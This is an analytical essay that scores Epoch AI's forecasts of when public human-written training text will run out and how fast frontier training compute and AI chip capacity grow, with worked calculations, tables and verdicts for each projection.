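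An interval around a fitted growth rate is also much narrower than an interval for a future value. Suppose an analyst finds growth of 4x a year, with a 95% interval from 3.5x to 4.5x. After three years, the fitted line will have risen between 43-fold and 91-fold. But if individual models typically fall within a factor of three of the line, the 95% interval for a particular model then is more like 20-fold to 200-fold, and even this assumes that the underlying rate stays the same. In the COVID-19 project, the 95% intervals for cases from a typical single team contained the outcome only 40% of the time. Combining the teams' forecasts raised this to 79%. EIA publishes how far its past projections were off at each distance into the future, from the first year to the fifteenth. Readers can use those errors to put a realistic interval around a new projection.

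The third problem is that many AI trends use only the models that set a record. Suppose ten models all have a true time horizon of 60 minutes, and the measurements have a typical error of 20%. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 78 minutes on average, because the top result usually has an error in its favour. With twenty models it will be about 82, so the record can rise just because more developers are releasing models. Using only records also hides slowdowns. If progress stalls for a year, no model sets a record, so the chart gains no new point and the fitted line stays as steep as before. Anyone testing a trend should therefore measure growth up to the day of the test, including the months since the last record.

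## Scoring the dates for running out of human-written text

Epoch AI has published two full versions of its projection of when AI developers will run out of human-written text. The November 2022 version projected that high-quality text would run out around 2024, and the June 2024 version moved the date to about 2028. Developers don't announce when they run out, so checking these dates requires comparing the size of training sets with an estimate of how much text exists, and Epoch AI has changed that estimate a great deal.

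### How the calculation works

The calculation needs the stock of usable text, the size of the largest training set, and the factor by which the largest training set grows each year:

years left = ln(stock ÷ largest training set) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If the stock is growing too, the analyst first divides the growth factor of the training sets by that of the stock.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text in 2022 by starting with sources they could count. They put digitised books at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, scientific papers at 0.6 to 1 trillion and public computer code at 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. Based on three existing training sets, they assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality collection, with filtered web pages supplying most of the rest. This gave an estimate of 9 trillion words, with a 90% interval from 4.6 to 17 trillion.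 They expected the stock to grow 4–5% a year, about as fast as the world economy.

They projected the growth of training sets in two ways. The first extended the past trend, a doubling every 15.8 months, or 1.7x a year. The second started from projected training compute. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Earlier research had found that the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with a hundred times more compute should use about ten times more text.

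The table shows their median dates in decimal years, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Stock | From past growth | From projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

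The dates for low-quality text and images rest on much rougher estimates. The range for low-quality text is about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, and its upper end comes from the two methods that Villalobos and colleagues trusted least. They thought a single rich company could very likely get 100 trillion words, but that collecting 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record private messages and phone calls. Their median for the stock of images, 4.4 trillion, is below the lower bound of its own interval, 8.1 trillion, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

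The published median date for running out of high-quality text is more than a year earlier than a simple calculation gives. In October 2022 the largest training set held about 2 trillion words, and the stock of high-quality text was 4.5 times larger. Training sets were growing 1.7x a year and the stock about 1.045x, so the ratio between them was shrinking by a factor of 1.62 a year. At that rate, training sets would match the stock in 3.1 years, in late 2025. The starting date probably explains the difference. A table of training sets from Epoch AI includes one of 1.9 trillion from March 2021, for Alibaba's M6-T model. Starting from that training set, the same growth rates give spring 2024.

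The published interval also looks too narrow. Uncertainty about the stock alone spreads the date over 2.7 years, but the interval from past growth covers only 2.2 years. That interval should also have allowed for uncertainty about the growth rate, since the doubling time could have been anywhere from 11.2 to 20.9 months.

### From 9 trillion words to 300 trillion tokens

In 2024 the same researchers estimated the effective stock, the amount of usable public human-written text adjusted for quality and for how often developers can reuse it in training. They first estimated the size of the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and scaled up. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

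After the adjustments, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. They projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with 2028 as the central date. The headline of PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* (2024) gave only the earliest year, 2026.

The central date is easy to reproduce. In April 2024 the largest known training set was the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3, a twentieth of the effective stock. Epoch AI then assumed that training compute grew 4x a year, so by the square-root rule training sets double every year. A twentyfold increase takes 4.3 doublings, so the stock runs out in August 2028. This ignores growth in the stock, which makes little difference because Google's index had fluctuated around a stable size for a decade.

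Villalobos and colleagues combined this compute-based projection with an extrapolation of past growth in training sets. The table starts from a training set of 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and shows how much the date depends on the growth rate and the stock of text. The lowest growth rate comes from the 2022 paper, the middle one follows from growth in compute, and the highest is the rate Epoch AI has more recently reported for language models in general.

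| Effective stock | 1.7x a year | 2x a year | 3.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2027.9 | 2027.0 | 2025.7 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2029.9 | 2028.6 | 2026.6 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 2032.2 | 2030.4 | 2027.5 |

The earliest and latest dates in the table are close to the ends of the published range.

The central date assumes that developers choose the size of model that gives the best performance for their compute. Many deliberately "overtrain" instead, which means they train a smaller model on more text because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and training takes about 6 FLOP per token per parameter. If a developer uses k times the best ratio, then

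training compute = 0.3 × (tokens)² / k

A developer that overtrains by a factor of k needs √k times as much text for the same compute. If training sets double yearly, a factor of 5 raises the need for text 2.2-fold and brings the date forward by 1.2 years, while a factor of 100 raises it tenfold and brings the date forward by 3.3 years. This matches the published results of 2027 for a factor of 5 and 2025 for a factor of 100.

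Villalobos and colleagues derived those factors from a simple model of a company that maximises its profits. In the model, the most profitable amount of overtraining rises as customers care more about price and quality. Nobody knows how much customers will care about either, so the two dates show how sensitive the projection is to developers' business decisions.

### Why the date moved by four years

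Villalobos and colleagues gave two reasons for the later date. In 2022 they had assumed that high-quality text was roughly half web pages and half curated sources such as books and papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could train models better than curated text. Because there is far more web text, this raised their estimate of the high-quality stock from roughly 10 trillion tokens to 50 trillion.

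Other researchers found that developers can train a model on the same text several times without much loss in performance. This raised the effective stock by a further 2x to 5x.

If training sets double every year, a 5x larger stock delays the date by 2.3 years, and reusing text delays it by another 1 to 2.3 years. Together these delays total 3.3 to 4.6 years, enough to explain the published shift. The factors are approximate, since multiplying them gives 100 to 250 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion.

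The finding about web text is new information about the quantity the 2022 paper tried to estimate. Villalobos and colleagues had listed among the paper's limitations that someone might find better ways to extract good text from low-quality sources. The finding about reuse is different. The 2022 paper defined the size of a training set as the number of unique words in it, so adding reuse to the stock changes the quantity being projected.

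Effective stock is arguably the more useful quantity, because developers care about when a shortage of text will hold them back, and reuse delays that. But judging whether the 2022 projection was right requires leaving reuse out. If the stock of high-quality text is 50 trillion tokens, and training sets double yearly from 15 trillion in April 2024, they would match the stock at the start of 2026. By this estimate, new information moved the date from 2024 to 2026, and the change of target moved it from 2026 to 2028.

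### What the 2022 projection scores

If 2028 stands in for the outcome, the 2022 interval from past growth gets an interval score of

2.2 + 20 × 2.3 = 48.2

The interval is 2.2 years wide and ends 2.3 years before 2028, a miss that the score multiplies by 20 for a 90% interval. The interval from projected compute scores worse, at 56.1. A much wider 90% interval, from 2020 to 2030, would have scored 10.

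However, 2028 is a weak substitute for an actual outcome. It comes from the same researchers using much the same method, so an error common to both versions would not show up in the score. Its range is also wide. The 2022 interval would score 8.2 if the text ran out at the start of 2026 and 128.2 if it ran out at the start of 2032. Most of the 48.2 comes from comparing the interval with a date for the effective stock, which the 2022 paper never set out to project. Against the 2026 date for unique high-quality text, the score is 8.2.

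In a narrow sense, the 2022 projection came true on time. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, so by April 2024 the largest training set had passed the 9 trillion words estimated as the whole stock. This happened because two errors offset each other. Training sets grew about 6x in the 18 months after October 2022, compared with 2.2x at the projected rate, and the stock was about five times larger than estimated.

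The training sets developers went on to use are better evidence than any later projection. Villalobos and colleagues expected training-set growth to slow sharply once developers had used up the stock of human-written text, because training sets could then grow only as fast as the stock, by 4–5% a year. In the year after Llama 3, the largest known training set more than doubled.

### Training sets since 2024

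Epoch AI's table of training sets, which runs to August 2025, includes these models. The last column shows the result of the overtraining formula for each.

| Model and developer | Date | Tokens | Training compute | Implied overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP | 9x |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | July 2024 | 16 trillion | 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP | 2x |
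| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview), Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP | 5x |
| Qwen3 235B, Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP | 81x |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 trillion | 4.9×10²⁴ FLOP | 1,400x |

Doubling every year from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 gives 30 trillion in April 2025, so Llama 4 matched the projection and Qwen3 was slightly above it. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and Qwen3, the largest training sets grew about 2.5x a year, well below the 3.7x that Epoch AI reports for language models and well above the rate in the 2022 paper. That paper built on Villalobos and Ho (2022), *Trends in training dataset sizes*, which estimated that language datasets had historically grown 1.6x a year, or 0.2 orders of magnitude.

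The figure of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b is probably wrong. Epoch AI lists only 23 trillion for a smaller sister model that OpenAI released the same day. The 150 trillion figure also implies an implausible overtraining factor, even allowing for the formula being based on models that use all their parameters for every token, which gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Llama 4 don't. If the figure were right, and all of those tokens were unique high-quality text, developers would have used up the 50 trillion tokens by August 2025, and the 2022 projection would have been right with a few weeks to spare.

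Epoch AI describes the sizes on this page as words, but its figure for Llama 3 matches the token count in the 2024 paper, so some entries may be about 25% too high as word counts. The table omits Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models, and its only OpenAI models after GPT-4 are the two gpt-oss models. One of these companies could have passed 50 trillion tokens earlier without outsiders knowing. The table also gives only a single total for each model, so readers can't separate human-written text from AI-generated text.

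### Training on something other than public text

Developers have several ways to keep scaling after public text runs short, which affects how much the date matters. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold a similar amount. Adding both would delay the date by only about a year and a half. They doubted that any developer could use all of this text, because it is private, owned by competing companies, and often low-quality.

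Images and video could add more. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, or roughly 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. After adjusting for quality and reuse, Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of text, images and video at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much a language model learns about text from pictures.

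Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, could in principle remove the limit. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a program can run generated code against tests and keep only the code that passes. Epoch AI noted that Meta used synthetic data for parts of Llama 3.1's training, such as handling long documents and using software tools. Generating synthetic data takes extra computation. Epoch AI estimated that a model reasoning step by step needs about ten times more computation to run, but its output is as good as that of a model trained with ten times more computation.

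Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of check. The model attempts a task many times and training rewards the successful attempts, so developers need tasks with checkable answers more than they need new text. Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* described developers' growing reliance on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main collection of text. According to some reports, developers could soon use as much compute for post-training as for the earlier stage.

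This weakens the link between compute and text that the 2024 projection depends on. If a developer moves half of its compute to post-training, its need for text falls by about 30% under the square-root rule, which delays the date by six months. A continuing shift would delay it further.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* extends the argument to AI systems that outperform people. Human writing can't supply examples of work better than any human's, so these systems would have to produce their own, which would slow progress without stopping it. Forethought says reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. That is plausible for games and problems with checkable answers, but harder to show for tasks such as judging a business plan, where nobody can quickly check the result.

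### Whether Epoch AI has updated the estimate

In August 2024, Epoch AI wrote that developers would hit a "data wall" for text in about five years, which means 2029. It based this on about 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web after removing duplicates, roughly 30 times the largest training set. This was its third definition of the stock in two years, and it includes low-quality pages but not reuse.

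In September 2025 Epoch AI wrote that public text "plausibly could be exhausted before 2027". That is earlier than the 2024 projection's central date of 2028 but within its interval. In the same report, Epoch AI said that developers were unlikely to run out of data overall by 2030, because they could also use images, video, sound and synthetic data.

As of late November 2026, the items posted since April on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page were about chips, data centres, computing budgets and the speed of models. None was a new estimate of the stock of text, so the June 2024 estimate is still the one to judge.

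### Doubts inside Epoch AI

Villalobos and colleagues, who published the 2022 dates, didn't expect a shortage of text to slow AI much. They estimated a 20% chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 by polling some of Epoch AI's staff and taking the geometric mean, a kind of average that gives more weight to low answers. They reasoned that developers had never been short of unlabelled data, so there were probably many easy ways to use it more efficiently that nobody had tried.

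Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, repeated this view in April 2023 in a comment under Sevilla (2023), *Announcing Epoch’s dashboard of key trends and figures in Machine Learning*. He described a "soft consensus" at Epoch AI that data would probably be a small obstacle to scaling compared with compute. The staff expected AI-generated text and better data efficiency to make up for the shortage. He said this was more intuition than rigorous research.

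In 2024 the researchers again expected developers to find substitutes, and they also calculated how far a developer could get without any. With the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, a developer could keep enlarging its models and gain as much as it would from up to 100 times more compute under ideal conditions. This would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would continue, but more and more slowly, for three to six more years.

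Epoch AI's forecast was therefore much less alarming than its projection. A significant slowdown in any year up to 2040 would count against the forecast if a shortage of data, rather than of money or chips, caused it. If no such slowdown comes, nobody can confirm that until 2040.

### Verdicts

| Projection | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 2023.5 to 2025.7, or 2023.2 to 2025.3 from compute (90%) | Missed |
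| 2022, low-quality text | 2028.4 to 2039.2, or 2034.6 to 2048.9 from compute (90%) | Open |
| 2022, images | 2037 to 2062.8, or 2032 to 2049.8 from compute (90%) | Open |
| 2024, effective stock | 2026 to 2032 (80%) | Open |
| 2024, with 5x overtraining | 2027, no interval | Open |
| 2024, with 100x overtraining | 2025, no interval | Unscorable |

The two 2022 intervals for high-quality text count as one miss, because they share the same estimate of the stock. This is still a miss even though the projection was conditional on no major gains in data efficiency. Reusing text is arguably such a gain, but the 50 trillion tokens don't include reuse, and the largest believable training set in Epoch AI's table was only 36 trillion tokens. The projection for unique text probably missed by only months. The central date of 2024 was further off, since Llama 3 used less than a third of the high-quality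 text that Epoch AI now thinks existed.

The 2025 date can't be scored because it assumed 100x overtraining, which didn't happen. The Llama models with the most compute in the table were overtrained by factors of about 2 and 5. Qwen3, a smaller model, was overtrained by nearly 100x, but with about a tenth of their compute.

The central 2024 projection will be wrong if the largest training set at the end of 2032 is still smaller than the effective stock. The projection put the largest set at about 90 trillion tokens by November 2026, but Epoch AI's table has no 2026 figure to compare with this. The outcome is still open, but it will become impossible to score if the leading developers keep the size of their training sets secret or mix in so much synthetic text that the totals are a poor measure of human writing.

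## Scoring the growth rate of frontier training compute

AI developers publish fewer details about their training runs than they used to, but outsiders can still estimate training compute, roughly by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Estimates published since 2018 put its doubling time between 3.4 and about six months. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, fits a doubling time near the slower end of that range. Growth since then is much harder to judge because outsiders have few estimates for 2026 models.

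### What each estimate counted

In 2018, OpenAI's post *AI and Compute* estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5x a year. It counted only the largest training runs between 2012 and 2017, from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, counted a broader set of notable models from 2010 onwards and found a doubling time of roughly six months. Epoch AI updated that work with data to May 2024 and fitted separate trends to several groups of models.

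| Published | Models counted | Growth a year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Largest runs, 2012 to 2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| 2022 | Notable models, 2010 to 2022 | About 4x | About 6 months |
| 2024 | Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months |
| 2024 | Notable models since February 2022 | 4.4x (1.5 to 11.8) | 5.6 months |
| 2024 | Top ten at release, since 2018, without AlphaGo | 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
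| 2024 | Top ten language models, since mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 months |
| November 2026 | Top five language models, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

The fall from 11.5x to 4x has at least two causes, one of which is a real slowdown. Training compute for Epoch AI's top-ten models grew 6.9x a year up to June 2020 but only 4.2x a year after 2018, and Epoch AI puts the change somewhere between late 2016 and the summer of 2019. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early researchers ran small experiments for the computers available, so they could grow quickly by using more of the existing hardware, whereas runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

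The other cause, the choice of models, helps explain why even 6.9x is far below 11.5x. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, one of the two game-playing systems that Epoch AI later left out because most of their compute went into simulating games. The 2022 paper also included many models that were far smaller than the largest of their time.

The step from 4x to 4.1x is the clearest case in the series of a revision caused by new data. Epoch AI kept counting notable models, tripled the number of compute estimates, and found almost the same growth rate. The two datasets share twelve years of models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would give.

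The estimate rose to 5x a year because it counted a different set of models. Epoch AI published 4.1x and 5.0x in the same article, from the same database. Training compute for language models as a whole grew 9.5x a year after June 2017, because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Once they had caught up, around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, growth among the largest ones slowed to about 5x a year. The later change from counting the top ten models to the top five probably matters little, because growth rates stayed fairly stable when Epoch AI varied the cut-off for frontier models between 1 and 20.

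Epoch AI summarized the growth in training compute as 4–5x a year. Compute for the largest models from individual companies fit that range loosely, growing 5x a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7x at Meta.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

Epoch AI checked its growth rate against GPT-4, but its data already included GPT-4. Grok 4 is a better test because xAI released it more than a year after the data ended.

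GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP and came out in March 2023. Grok 4 followed 2.32 years later, so

4x a year: 2×10²⁵ × 4^2.32 ≈ 5.0×10²⁶ FLOP

5x a year: 2×10²⁵ × 5^2.32 ≈ 8.4×10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which is almost exactly what growth of 4x a year predicts and well below what 5x a year predicts. The table repeats the calculation from other starting models. The last column gives the growth rate that would lead from each model to Grok 4.

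| Starting model | Training compute | Projected at 4x | Projected at 5x | Rate that reaches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3×10²³ FLOP | 3.6×10²⁶ | 1.1×10²⁷ | 4.3x |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2×10²⁵ FLOP | 5.0×10²⁶ | 8.4×10²⁶ | 4.0x |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5×10²⁵ FLOP | 4.5×10²⁶ | 6.5×10²⁶ | 4.3x |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4×10²⁶ | 1.8×10²⁶ | 15x |

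Llama 3.1 is a bad starting point because Google's Gemini Ultra had already used more compute seven months earlier. A line from Llama 3.1 to Grok 4 therefore mixes growth at the frontier with the gap between Meta's model and the leaders. The other three rows give growth of 4.0x to 4.3x a year, near the 4.1x that Epoch AI found for notable models and the 4.2x it found for the frontier since 2018. Extrapolating at the 5x rate for language models overshoots Grok 4's compute by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3.

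Grok 4 is only one model, and nobody outside xAI knows its training compute exactly. If the estimate is twice the true figure, growth since GPT-4 was 3.0x a year, and if it is half the true figure, growth was 5.4x. A test like this can't distinguish 4x annual growth from 5x, but it can rule out OpenAI's 2018 rate, which would have taken GPT-3's successors to about 8×10²⁸ FLOP by July 2025, over 150 times Grok 4's compute.

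The growth rates are less accurate at predicting when models cross particular thresholds. Starting from GPT-4, growth of 4x a year implies a first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2024, and 5x implies March 2024. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in the dataset above that level is Grok 3, from February 2025. The projected dates were nine and eleven months too early, even though the same rates were fairly accurate five months later. Record training compute rises in jumps, so a smooth trend line often gives the wrong date for the next one.

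### Models that outsiders can't measure

Epoch AI also concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, a less capable model released that February. This doesn't contradict the growth rate, which tracks the largest runs rather than the most capable models. It does weaken one reason for caring about the rate, since a company that can improve its main product without a bigger run has less need to keep making its runs bigger.

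If training compute had grown 4x a year since GPT-4, the largest run by late November 2026 would have used about 3.4×10²⁷ FLOP. At 5x a year, it would have used 7.7×10²⁷. If Grok 4 were still the largest run, growth would have been only 2.4x a year. Determining which is closest requires compute estimates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Josh You writes in a footnote to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Epoch has "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025".

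Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives a growth rate of 5x a year for the training compute of language models. It puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000x. At 5x a year, that takes 5.7 years, which runs from the start of 2020 to the autumn of 2025. Another year at that rate would have brought the total to around 50,000x. Either the underlying data stop in 2025 or growth has been slower than 5x a year, and the footnote makes the first explanation more likely. None of the findings that Epoch AI listed on its scaling page between April and late November 2026 updated the growth rate of training compute.

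The number of chips a company has limits the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, and Epoch AI assumes that training runs achieve between 20% and 60% of a chip's peak speed. At 30%, the whole fleet would do about 4.4×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

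OpenAI added a lot of chips during 2026. With twice as many, it would have needed about 40% of them for 100 days to match the 4x projection, and nearly 90% to match the 5x one. It also needs chips to serve hundreds of millions of users and to run experiments. Growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 therefore looks hard to reach by the end of 2026, while 4x looks feasible, though a higher training speed or a longer run would make both easier to reach. This calculation gives an upper limit and doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used.

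### Why Epoch AI expects slower growth

Money is one limit on the growth of training compute, because a developer that keeps up the pace has to more than triple its spending every year. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5x a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49x as much performance as the year before. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x, close to the measured annual growth in compute.

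Second and Ho (2025) argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that investors will commit such sums in stages, seeing what each expansion earns before deciding on the next. Each expansion also takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to obtain. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large power plant two to three, and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five.

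Second and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the result. They estimated that OpenAI had $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer waits push that to about 2035. Adding a year for each tenfold step would explain only about two years of that delay, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two steps. The rest comes from the way they let the waits accumulate. Their estimate of the effect is shaky, since a later passage uses eight months per tenfold step as the working figure and treats four months as plausible. They also point to xAI, which built its Colossus data centre in 122 days when a project of that size usually takes one to two years.

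This argument is about a company's total stock of compute. Epoch AI acknowledged that developers could keep growing individual training runs by 5x a year for one to two years from September 2025 by giving training a larger share of their chips.

The slowdown hadn't shown up in company spending a year later. OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, both faster than the 2.2x in the lead-time calculation.

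Another limit is how long a run can last. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Past a certain length, a developer does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms than to keep an old run going. Epoch AI estimates that length at 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2) and expects developers to reach it around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). If training time then stopped growing and nothing else compensated, annual growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x, or from 4x to 2.9x. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

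Epoch AI's projections differ on when training runs will reach the nine-month limit. The 2025 report on compute thresholds starts from runs of 100 days and lengthens them by only about 13% a year in the median case, so they would reach the limit well into the 2030s.

### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators need to know how many models will exceed a given training compute threshold, as well as how much compute the largest will use. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

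| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | | 10 | |
| 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2028 | | 80 | |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The calculation first projects the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and training time. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6x a year until 2030. The calculation then distributes each year's other models below the largest one, following the pattern of models from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed the threshold. A model made by further training an existing one isn't counted separately, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model.

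The growth rate of the largest run matters less here than it would in a projection of a single model. If growth is 4.0x a year instead of 4.6x, the largest run is only about a quarter smaller after two years. The distribution of models below the largest run matters more, because basing it on one unusual year instead of another can change the count by up to a factor of two.

The first version of the median scenario for 2030 implied more electricity use than Epoch AI thought plausible, so its staff cut the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. All the training runs together would still need around 50 gigawatts, compared with about 1 gigawatt in 2026.

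The published 80% intervals are too narrow for the outcome because they cover uncertainty about chip performance, training time and the distribution of models, but not about spending, the total number of models or the number near the frontier. Those three vary between scenarios, and Epoch AI didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. A reader can therefore check whether the actual count fell between the conservative and aggressive figures, but can't calculate a proper interval score.

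The projection for the start of 2026 can now be checked by counting the models above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's public database. The count would tend to be too low, because it would omit models without a compute estimate, and estimates are scarcest for the closed models most likely to exceed that threshold. A count of ten or more would therefore show that the projection held, while six or seven would be weak evidence either way.

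A higher threshold would make a sharper test. Epoch AI projected that models above 10²⁷ FLOP would appear about a year after those above 10²⁶, which means early 2026. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at 4x a year gives January 2026. A credible estimate of one model's training compute could settle whether the threshold was crossed on time.

### Seven months or nine

In a *Data Insights* headline on 9 January 2026, Epoch AI reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. On 29 October, it reported that new global capacity was doubling every nine months. The difference does not necessarily mean that growth slowed during 2026, or that one figure covers all the world's chips and the other only new ones.

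Both estimates track quarterly sales of AI chips and differ mainly in their starting year. For the January estimate, Epoch AI fitted a line to the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents.

The January trend line starts in 2022 and shows growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7x to 4.1x. The October line starts in 2024 and shows 2.5x. Only the January line includes the rush for chips after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the data behind it, sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later, a factor of 5.9. Growth did slow, mostly around the beginning of 2024, two years before the seven-month headline. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

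The January estimate also has incomplete coverage, since its data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon start only in 2024. Epoch AI made no correction because those companies accounted for under 10% of production by then. That is true of cumulative sales, but the trend is fitted to quarterly sales, and the three companies made about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. The series therefore jumps in 2024 partly because it starts counting more companies. If the three had held the same share in 2022 and 2023, the fitted growth would drop from 3.3x to about 2.9x a year. Their earlier share was probably smaller, so the corrected rate is probably between those two figures.

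The total stock of chips can grow at a different rate from sales. Epoch AI estimated that the stock roughly tripled in 2025, while sales, measured in computing power, grew 2.7x. After a surge in sales, the older stock is small compared with the new chips, so the total keeps growing quickly for a while even as sales growth slows. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

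Several other Epoch AI figures sound much like these two.

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold per quarter (January 2026) | Since 2022 | 3.3x | 7 months |
| Computing power sold per quarter (October 2026) | Since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Total computing power of Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 2.3x | 10 months |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3x | 7 months |
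| Leading AI supercomputers | Since 2019 | 2.5x | 9 months |

Epoch AI published the seven-month figure for the largest data centre in June 2026, so two unrelated seven-month claims were circulating that summer. Epoch AI's supercomputer figure matches the October rate for chip sales, though it tracks individual machines. Epoch AI's Nvidia-only estimate covers a longer period and leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips.

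The nine-month figure matters for training compute because the largest run can't outgrow the world's supply of chips forever. A run that grows 5x a year while supply grows 2.5x takes up twice as large a share of the world's computing power each year. Making runs longer offsets some of that increase, but only until they reach the duration limit. In a similar calculation for companies, You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if they quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own, they reach about 80% in five years, or in three if the world's total grows only 2.5x a year. After that, their growth has to slow to the pace of chip production, unless production speeds up.

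### Verdicts

None of the growth rates came with a prediction interval for a future model's training compute. This section therefore allows an error of a factor of two in either direction when judging projections from GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to Grok 4.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2018, doubling every 3.4 months, if extended to 2025 | Missed |
| 2022, doubling about every six months | Held to July 2025 |
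| 2024, 4–5x a year | Held to July 2025 |
| 5x a year for frontier language models, through 2030 | Open |
| 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 | Unscorable |
| 30, 80 and 235 such models by 2027, 2028 and 2030 | Open |
| Training time reaches its limit between August 2025 and September 2029 | Open |
| Trillion-dollar cluster delayed from about 2030 to 2035 | Open |

OpenAI published its 2018 rate as a measured trend with no date attached, so the miss counts against the people who extended it, some of them years later. The 2022 and 2024 rates are nearly the same and were tested against the same model, so they count as one success. That success covers only the lower half of the 4–5x range, because growth at 5x from GPT-3 overshoots Grok 4 by slightly more than the factor of two allowed.

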